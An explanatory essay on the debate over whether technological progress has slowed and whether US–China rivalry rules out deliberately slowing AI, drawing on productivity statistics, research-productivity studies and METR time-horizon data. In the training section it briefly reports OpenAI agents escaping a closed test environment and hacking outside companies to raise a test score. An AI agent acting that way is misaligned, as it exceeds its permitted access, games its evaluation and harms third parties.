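# Is technological progress slowing, and does US–China rivalry rule out slowing AI?

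## Two meanings of slowing down

Technological progress is growth in what people can produce and do with the labour and materials they have, and its rate has varied. Some economists, including Robert Gordon, argue that it has slowed in the United States since about 1970. Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history and future of technology, covers this debate at length. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI), by contrast, seems to be speeding up. AI has improved so quickly that in September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies said its development needs to slow down, as Huamani and Chan reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A common reply is that the United States should not slow down, because China would catch up or pull ahead.

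"Slowing" has two meanings here. A *deceleration* is a fall in the rate of technological progress that nobody chose. Whether one is under way is a factual question that measurements can in principle answer. A *deliberate slowdown* is a choice by companies or states to develop AI less quickly than they could. Whether that choice would be wise depends partly on measurements, but also on how much risk people will accept and what they expect rivals to do. Headlines use the word for both. The title of Zitron's *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026), from a newsletter critical of the AI industry, is a factual claim about deceleration. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) is about a deliberate slowdown that company leaders have offered to carry out.

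People arguing about a slowdown switch from one meaning to the other. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which one model would improve itself and leave all others behind. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post, which says that the leading models instead had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. His claim was about how fast AI had moved up to that month, and he added that the situation "could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Another White House official, Sriram Krishnan, went further and called "disproven" the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would arrive any time soon.

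A blog essay from that period, *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, objects that the evidence ruled out AGI only within a very narrow window, while officials treated it as a reason to make policy as if AGI were decades away. The essay compares this to hearing a warning about Covid in November 2019, knowing nobody who has it by February 2020, and concluding that it was a false alarm. The fact that AGI has not arrived yet does not imply that it will not arrive soon, and even a correct forecast of slow progress would not show that governments should do without the means to slow AI later.

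People can also make the opposite mistake and take rapid progress as proof that nobody could choose a slower pace. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* was an early attempt to get people to consider that choice again. People who feared a catastrophic AI system had mostly planned to build a safer one first. The essay argues that they should also consider not building the dangerous one, at least while its dangers remain unclear.

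### How the two questions connect

How fast AI advances still matters a great deal to the choice. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who formerly built AI systems for the government, explain why in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay that the site Kritik Bakis reposted. They first ask whether AI will accelerate towards *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, or level off for a long while.

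If AI's capabilities level off, it would still be useful in industry and war, but there would be less danger of losing control of it and so less reason to slow it on purpose. There would also be less to gain from winning a race, and Sullivan and Feldman would put more effort into spreading existing systems than into building the next one.

Suppose AI progress accelerates through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Safety researchers would have less time to understand each generation of models before the next one arrived, which is a reason to slow down. But a lead of a few months might also grow instead of fading. At the extreme, it could become a *decisive strategic advantage*, large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, which is a reason to fear slowing down. Evidence that AI is speeding up therefore strengthens both sides of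 the argument. It makes the question of whether US–China rivalry rules out slowing AI more important, but doesn't answer it.

AI can also progress at a different rate from technology as a whole. Someone can consistently believe that progress in transport, energy and medicine has been disappointing for fifty years and that AI is advancing rapidly. They may also consider slower AI progress a greater loss, since AI might be what revives progress in those other fields.

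### Measures of progress

Economists often start with *labour productivity*, which is output per hour worked. It rises when a firm buys more machines of an old design as well as when somebody invents a better machine. It misses most of the value of things people use for free. Roots of Progress gives the example of Wikipedia, Google and YouTube. When people switch to them from paid services, measured output shrinks, although the users are better off.

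*Total factor productivity* (TFP) removes the effect of the extra machines. It is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain, and economists often use it as a measure of technology. The usual calculation is:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours worked)

If a country's output and capital each grow by 3% in a year and hours worked grow by 1%, its labour productivity grows by about 2%. If a third of income goes to the owners of capital, TFP growth is 3% minus a third of capital growth (1%) and two-thirds of the growth in hours (0.67%), or about 1.3%. The gap between labour productivity growth and TFP growth is the contribution of giving each worker more equipment. TFP captures improvements in how an economy combines its inputs. But it is calculated as a remainder, so it also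 includes the effects of booms, recessions and errors in the other figures, and it misses free goods just as labour productivity does.

*Research productivity* is the rate of progress per unit of research effort, for instance the yearly percentage gain in crop yields divided by the number of scientists working on them. It measures how hard further improvement has become. It can fall while progress holds steady. If a field needs twice as many scientists to keep improving at the same rate, its research productivity has halved. It leaves out any discovery whose benefits aren't counted in the chosen measure of progress, such as a crop that tastes better but yields no more.

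New inventions can take years to show up in national statistics because firms first have to adopt them and reorganise around them. But tests of AI capability can be run on a new model as soon as it exists. The most common kind is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems that a computer or an expert can grade. Benchmarks measure skill at defined tasks but miss the parts of a job that are hard to grade, and they stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right.

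Two other measures avoid some of these problems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a four-hour time horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The model itself may take more or less time. This measure puts weak and strong models on one scale, but it does not cover kinds of work unlike the test tasks. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. It shows small improvements that a benchmark would miss, but it does not include anything that later training adds.

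The time horizon of AI models can double in a year when labour productivity barely changes, and both figures can be correct.

### How companies make a frontier model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of values called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights in two main stages.

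The first is *pretraining*. The model receives passages from an enormous collection of text and code and predicts, fragment by fragment, what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct fragments slightly more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because these help it predict. At the end of pretraining, it only continues the text it is given.

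The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a faulty program, and a human judge, another model or an automatic check scores each attempt. The software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage plays a large part in turning a text predictor into an *agent*, a system that works on a task over many steps and uses other software along the way.

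A model can also learn to raise its score in ways its developers never wanted. *Misalignment* is a gap between a system's goals or behaviour and what its developers intended, and *alignment* is the work of closing that gap. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

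Both stages of training need *compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Pretraining processes the whole collection of text, and reinforcement learning generates and grades huge numbers of attempts. Companies do this in data centres that link many thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. Many leaders of AI companies believe in *scaling laws*, which Segal describes in *The AI Balance of Power* as predictable gains in performance from larger models, more data and more computing power. If those laws hold, the number and quality of a country's chips largely determine how good its models can be. This is the reasoning behind American *export controls*, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. As of May 2025, by Segal's figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%.

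Weights are much easier to move than chips because they are computer files, which a thief can copy or an owner can publish. A rival can also use *distillation*, training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers.

The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) and Meta. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), which have published the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Most American AI funding is private. Segal compares more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. So the companies make the initial decisions about how fast to go, and the US government influences them through rules, contracts and encouragement.

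### Pausing, pacing and slowing alone

A deliberate slowdown can be a *pause*, which stops the training of more capable models for a time, or *pacing*, which lets capabilities grow no faster than safety work can follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it, but that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, traces the preference for pacing to a fatalistic belief in the industry that somebody will eventually build any technology that is possible. On this view, an indefinite pause is impractical, and the most anyone can do is slow development somewhat.

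People who favour pacing AI can still disagree several-fold about how fast it should advance. Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast" and hopes to gain perhaps a year or two. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a far slower schedule, on which as much progress as was made in 2025 would take five to ten years. One claimed advantage is that nobody would have to judge the right moment to start or stop.

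Others want the ability to slow AI development but don't yet want to use it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that many signatories "don't want a pause" but want the option of slowing later, with support from a third party. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, uses the broader term "capability restraint" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

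A slowdown of any form is *unilateral* if one party slows whatever the others do, and *mutual* if each slows on condition that the others do too. OpenAI slowed unilaterally when it paused its own model training after the July incident. Under a mutual proposal summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai, frontier laboratories in several countries would suspend work together, subject to *verification*, the means of checking that each party is keeping the agreement. In September 2026, a group of American state lawmakers asked the companies for a mutually agreed pacing framework in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). Martin and Axios both call the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Whether the label fits depends on how each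 side ranks the outcomes.

Export controls and delayed releases are not necessarily deliberate slowdowns in this sense. Governments use export controls to slow others, and a company that withholds a finished model from customers may still use it to build the next one.

Whether a slowdown is mutual or unilateral also depends on who counts as a party. Amodei's plan begins with a step that Anthropic is taking alone, giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. The next steps are common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. If all the American companies agreed to limits and the Chinese companies continued at full speed, the slowdown would be mutual among the American companies but unilateral for the United States. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could accept that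 fairly comfortably if China were not racing and found it hard to catch up. If China were racing hard towards a superintelligence that is difficult to copy, they think a mutual agreement is plausible but fragile.

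## The case that technological progress has slowed

In 2011 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published *The Great Stagnation*, a short book that gave the idea its name. Cowen argued that the United States had grown rich partly by using up "low-hanging fruit". Settlers took cheap land, schools reached bright children who would once have had little education, and firms built on powerful inventions such as electricity and the car. Cowen argued that most of these opportunities had been used up by the early 1970s, and the incomes of typical families began to rise more slowly. Cowen wrote that, apart from the internet, a middle-class household used much the same machines as in the 1950s.

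Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, began making a similar argument in public that year. He thinks progress in energy, transport and medicine (the world of "atoms") largely stalled while computers and software (the world of "bits") kept improving. In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026), he says that "technology" in 1967 meant rockets, supersonic aircraft, new medicines and high-yield farming as well as computers, but that today it mostly means computers. He takes the narrower meaning as a sign that fewer fields are advancing.

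Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, made the most detailed historical case for a slowdown in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was exceptional because it brought electric light, running water, cars and antibiotics to ordinary families, changes a society can make only once. Getting running water transforms a household far more than later improvements to the tap do. In Gordon's view, progress since 1970 has been rapid mainly in entertainment, communications and computing, which account for a small part of people's spending.

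Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues in *How Progress Ends* (2025) that decentralised systems are good at producing new technologies because somebody with an odd idea can try several possible backers. Large, centralised organisations are better at spreading proven ones. In his view, a country stagnates when it keeps institutions suited to one of these tasks after its economy has come to depend on the other. Frey sees that danger in both the United States, where established firms have gained power over markets and politics, and China, where the Communist Party has tightened its control.

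These accounts imply different futures. If Gordon is right, nobody can do much to bring back the growth of the past. Thiel and Frey think people caused much of the slowdown and could reverse it. Cowen expected new sources of easy growth to appear, and wrote in his subtitle that America "will (eventually) feel better".

### Productivity growth since 1870

Gordon estimates that American output per hour grew by about 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at a growth rate of 2.8% and in 44 years at 1.6%.

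The fall looks steeper in total factor productivity (TFP), which leaves out the effect of giving each worker more equipment:

| Period | US TFP growth per year (Gordon) |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.9% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.6% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4% |

The partial recovery after 1994 came as businesses bought computers and connected them to the internet. Gordon considered it a one-off, and the data up to 2019 support his view. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour productivity growth in businesses outside farming at about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, roughly half the rate between 1947 and 1973.

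How severe the slowdown looks depends on the period used for comparison. Output per hour has grown only a little more slowly since 1970 than it did between 1870 and 1920. The figures are clear evidence that the unusually fast growth of 1920 to 1970 ended, but weaker evidence that progress is now slow by the standards of industrial history. They cannot show why the fast growth ended.

### More researchers for the same growth

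One possible reason is that new ideas have become harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for evidence of this by splitting growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing spending on research by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired.

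Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treat this growth, around 35% a year, as steady from 1971 to 2014. Over those years the research effort of chip firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold, so research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort, fell by a factor of 18. The version published in the American Economic Review, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), keeps the 18-fold figure. In the working paper, the industry-wide fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which research they count.

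Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole:

| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
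| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Some of these results depend on what counts as research. The crop figures cover only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues add research on pesticides and other crop protection, the fall for corn shrinks to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rises. For the two diseases, they measure effort by the number of published clinical trials, and counting all publications instead gives smaller falls. Research productivity for cancer as a whole rose until the mid-1980s, then fell. Still, almost every version of the calculation shows a decline.

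The rise in research effort accounts for a factor of 23 in the 41-fold decline in research productivity for the American economy, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of 2. The result also depends on how Bloom and colleagues define an idea, which is as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Farmers who add two bushels an acre every year are improving by 4% a year when they start from 50 bushels, but by only 1% once they reach 200. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve.

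There is a way for harder research to become slower growth, though. In the type of model that Bloom and colleagues think best fits their evidence, long-run growth follows this rule:

growth rate = growth rate of research effort ÷ β

β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. The estimate for the American economy is 3.4, so keeping TFP growth at 1% a year would require research effort to grow by 3.4% a year. If the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would fade. A country can increase research effort for decades by raising the share of its people who do research, but not forever, unless machines can take over some of the work.

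Chips have the lowest β in the study, at 0.2. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because firms added many researchers, which they did because each increase in effort still produced a lot of progress. So a steep fall in research productivity doesn't necessarily mean that a field is nearly exhausted.

### Medicines and aircraft

The drug industry has a similar problem. In a 2012 paper, Jack Scannell and colleagues counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. From 1950, the number halved about every nine years, a fall of roughly 80-fold. They named this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards.

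Scannell and colleagues suggested several causes. One, a form of the low-hanging-fruit argument, is that a new medicine has to improve on all the good, cheap ones that already exist, as if every new band had to be better than the Beatles. They also blamed regulators for becoming more cautious after each failure and rarely relaxing afterwards.

Research productivity for new drugs fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007 but had partly recovered by 2014, according to Bloom and colleagues. Counting approvals is a crude measure, since a slightly better antacid counts as much as the first effective treatment for a deadly disease.

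Thiel also points to life expectancy, which he says is rising more slowly than it did earlier in the twentieth century. He is right about the United States, where Bloom and colleagues give gains of about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the century and 1.8 years per decade since 1950. But they also cite work showing that women's life expectancy in whichever country led at the time rose by a steady 2.4 years per decade from 1840 until at least the start of this century. The best achievable life expectancy apparently kept rising steadily while the United States fell behind it.

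Travel speed is Thiel's most vivid example. The Harvard Salient quotes him on three centuries of faster sailing ships, then faster railways, then faster cars and aircraft, ending with Concorde, which flew at about twice the speed of sound until airlines retired it in 2003. Current airliners cruise at about the same speed as the jets of the late 1950s. Thiel adds that airport security has made whole journeys slower than they were in the 1990s.

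The stall in airliner speeds is weak evidence that engineers ran out of ideas. Concorde burned so much fuel that few people could afford a ticket, and the US government banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Top speed also doesn't measure most of what passengers gained over those decades, which was cheaper and much safer flying.

### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Productivity statistics miss any discovery that has no quick commercial use. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, tried to measure science more directly through citations. They reasoned that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later researchers will cite the paper and stop citing the earlier work, but if it builds on that work, they will go on citing both.

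The CD index turns this into a number. Take all the later papers that cite either the paper in question or something in its list of references. Let F be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then:

CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

A paper's CD score runs from −1, if it entirely consolidates earlier work, to 1, if it entirely displaces it. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only its references, its score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. Five years after publication, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, which used existing theorems to calculate the structure of electrons in matter, scored −0.22. Both papers led to Nobel prizes.

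Park and colleagues calculated the index for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. The average fell in every broad field, including from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Average scores for patents fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. Titles also came to use a narrower range of words and fewer new combinations of them.

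However, the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed almost constant. Average disruptiveness fell because the number of other papers grew enormously. As with Moore's law, a growing research effort produced a steady flow of important results. Someone who cares about how often breakthroughs arrive could conclude from the same data that progress has not slowed.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) made a more basic objection in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later papers as citing those references, so B and R are both zero. The index is then F ÷ F, which gives even an ordinary paper the maximum disruptiveness score of 1, as long as anyone has cited it.

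Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. A fault in the plotting software had left them out of the original study's histograms but not its averages. Holst and colleagues checked a random 100 papers and 100 patents that had this score and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Such entries were more common in older records, and excluding them reduced the decline for patents and almost eliminated it for papers. On this account, the original graphs mostly reflect improvements in record-keeping.

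Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' data were worse. The critics had used a different database, about 20% of which was editorials, book reviews and other items that rarely cite anything. It also included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several dozen Curious George and Dr Seuss picture books. Park and colleagues' database contained 48 of the 100 papers that the critics had checked by hand, and it recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. Park and colleagues also ran the critics' statistical model, which adjusts separately for papers without references, on their own data. Disruptiveness still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which is close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

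Nature published the critique and a reply together on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics had softened their claim. The published critique's title, as listed by their university, VUB, says only that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the decline.

Some decline seems to remain after the adjustments, but it is much smaller than the famous graphs showed. The raw averages fell by 0.36 to 0.48 in the fields above, compared with 0.082 after the adjustments, which also account for other changes in citation habits. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn’t slowing after all* discusses one such change, the growth of reference lists. A longer list gives later authors more chances to cite one of its entries, which lowers the paper's score even if the science is equally original.

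The index is also a doubtful measure of disruption. In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested an index with the same formula as CD on papers associated with major prizes or named as breakthroughs. They measured how often a randomly chosen honoured paper scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The index averaged 47%, while counting citations gave 95%. Prizes are an imperfect test, because some of them reward consolidating work such as Kohn and Sham's. But because the index did no better than chance at identifying celebrated discoveries, it is weak evidence that science as a whole has slowed.

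### Free goods and missing output

Other critics think people like Thiel are looking for the wrong kind of progress. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a reply to one of his interviews, argues that small advances and new combinations of existing technology often add up to a transformation. This is plausible and describes the internet well. But if small advances had added up to as much as electricity and cars did, we would expect to see the effect in productivity growth by now, unless the statistics don't capture it.

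Productivity statistics leave out most of the value of free digital services. In 2017, Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, examined whether this omission could explain the weak growth after 2004. Had productivity kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, the American economy would have produced nearly $3 trillion more in 2015. Most estimates of the value of free digital services were far smaller. Productivity also slowed in many other rich countries, and the size of the slowdown had little to do with how much each country used or produced digital technology.

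Unmeasured benefits from free digital goods also fit the timing of the slowdown poorly, because productivity growth fell sharply in the 1970s, two decades before most people had heard of the internet. Gordon points out that earlier figures also missed most of the benefit of indoor plumbing and of antibiotics that saved children's lives. For measurement errors to explain the slowdown, they would have to be larger now than they were then. Leaving out free digital goods probably makes recent growth look lower than it was, but it doesn't seem to account for most of the fall.

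### Scarce ideas or weaker effects

A different group of economists accepts that growth has been disappointing but denies that ideas are the cause. Bloom and colleagues treat growth itself as the measure of new ideas, so they cannot tell a shortage of ideas from a failure to make use of them. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separate the two by using patents to count ideas. In effect, they split research productivity like this:

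growth ÷ research = (patents ÷ research) × (growth ÷ patents)

One study linked patents to census records for all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same puzzle Bloom and colleagues described. But patents per dollar of research rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% typically got about 2.6% more patents afterward. By the 2010s the figure was 4.8%. The link between a firm's patents and its later growth in sales per worker was at least as strong as before, but growth from other sources weakened, especially after 2002.

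Fort and colleagues found similar increases when they counted only breakthrough patents or weighted patents by citations from other firms, which suggests the increases didn't arise just because patents became easier to get or less valuable. Worthless patents should also have weakened the link between patents and growth. The researchers acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the unpatented ones might matter more and be getting scarcer. They also raise the possibility that firms now gain less from other firms' ideas. If so, the two camps disagree much less, because ideas that help only their inventors do little for the economy as a whole.

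One of their findings supports Thiel's contrast between bits and atoms. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% by the 2010s, when firms in information, management and professional services had 66%. Some of this may reflect companies that design physical products and pay others to make them, but the shift is strikingly large.

*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that the return on research in manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It also finds that research now loses its value faster and that technological rivalry has increased. This could explain how individual firms can earn high returns while overall growth is slow, since part of what one firm gains from a new product comes from making a competitor's product obsolete.

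Growiec, McAdam and Mućk blame the slowdown on a shortage of research equipment. They estimate that researchers and equipment are complements, so adding researchers without more laboratories and instruments yields less and less. Once they allow for this, the productivity of research *labour* rises by about 1% a year. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find, because markets have got worse at turning inventions into productivity.

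Fort et al. and Bloom et al. start from the same disappointing growth and disagree mostly about its cause. Their dispute is unsettled, but neither group is trying to show that American productivity grew faster than officially measured.

### Rules, institutions and what has changed since 2020

Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, blames stagnation on rules and dysfunction in a few very large industries. Land-use restrictions limit building, obstacles to new projects hold back energy and transport, and the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. Computers and phones did not remove these bottlenecks, so Dourado thinks impressive progress in software could coexist with general stagnation.

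Thiel agrees about regulation but traces it to a fear of science. In the Harvard Salient interview, he argues that the atomic bomb created this fear and that a more cautious culture followed a generation later. He suspects that American nuclear regulators were really trying to stop the spread of weapons after India tested a bomb in 1974, but this is conjecture. He also says they have approved basically no reactor designs since then, which is an exaggeration, because they certified the AP1000 reactor that now runs in Georgia. Thiel also argues that science has become bureaucratic. There are about 100 times as many new PhDs each year as in the 1920s, so even if progress were as fast as it was then, the average scientist would be 99% less productive. This is the same arithmetic as for Moore's law, and it is equally compatible with research having become harder. Thiel resists that explanation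 partly because he finds it self-serving.

If the regulatory explanation is even partly right, some of the slowdown was a side effect of decisions that governments made for other reasons, such as improving safety or limiting aircraft noise. The slowdown would then be a poor guide to how fast technology could advance under different rules, or in industries with few rules.

Nearly all of the evidence is American, and most of it ends between 2010 and 2019. It is strongest for economy-wide productivity and for research productivity in chips, crops and medicine. It is weak for science in general, and for transport it consists mainly of examples. Even Park and colleagues cite studies in which a few young or rapidly changing fields, including AI, have become *more* disruptive.

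Thiel still held in 2026, as he had in 2020, that progress had slowed, though he described AI as a revolution and complained that universities had contributed little to it. He never claimed that all progress had stopped. Cowen's view has changed somewhat more. At the end of 2020, as the first mRNA vaccines arrived, he blogged about what an end to the stagnation might look like. But in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025), he expects much of the economy to adopt AI slowly, because a large part of the economy already consists of inefficient, government-run or subsidised sectors. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that when intelligence becomes plentiful, the other constraints on growth matter more.

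## The case that AI is advancing fast and speeding up

In early 2025 the best AI models completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person just under an hour. By November 2026 they could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produced both estimates. It introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores were hard to relate to real work.

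### How METR measures a time horizon

The calculation has three steps, as *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains. Researchers first time skilled people on a range of tasks, from a few seconds' work to many hours'. They then have a model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. METR's standard curve has this form:

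chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on a third of eight-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

The time a task took people was a good guide to whether AI models could do it. In early 2025, models almost always succeeded on tasks that took people a few minutes and rarely succeeded on those that took more than about four hours, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a newsletter summary of the original study.

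METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026 it revised its tasks and found a doubling time of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The data therefore show one clear speed-up, around 2024, followed by fast but fairly steady exponential growth.

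Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, she considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Long horizons are hard to measure because somebody has to build long tasks and pay experts to complete them. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it guessed how long a person would take.

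Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later. According to the essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, its scores on other tests implied a horizon of around 40 hours, while METR's longest task took 30. A model that passes most of the longest tasks would get similar results whether its horizon was just beyond them or far beyond them. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but the title of the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also includes the warning that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

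Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons more than the horizons' growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for such errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

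Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 can therefore take much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models passed through that lower range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so the growth in their horizons in those years probably overstates their improvement. This can't explain the fast growth since then, because above 30 minutes the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes.

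### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Anyone can make a trend look steeper at the end by choosing where to split it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, guarded against this by testing which curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to. It used four metrics:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks
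- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch built the last two indices with a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the results together gives each model an ability score, even when an old model and a new one took mostly different tests.

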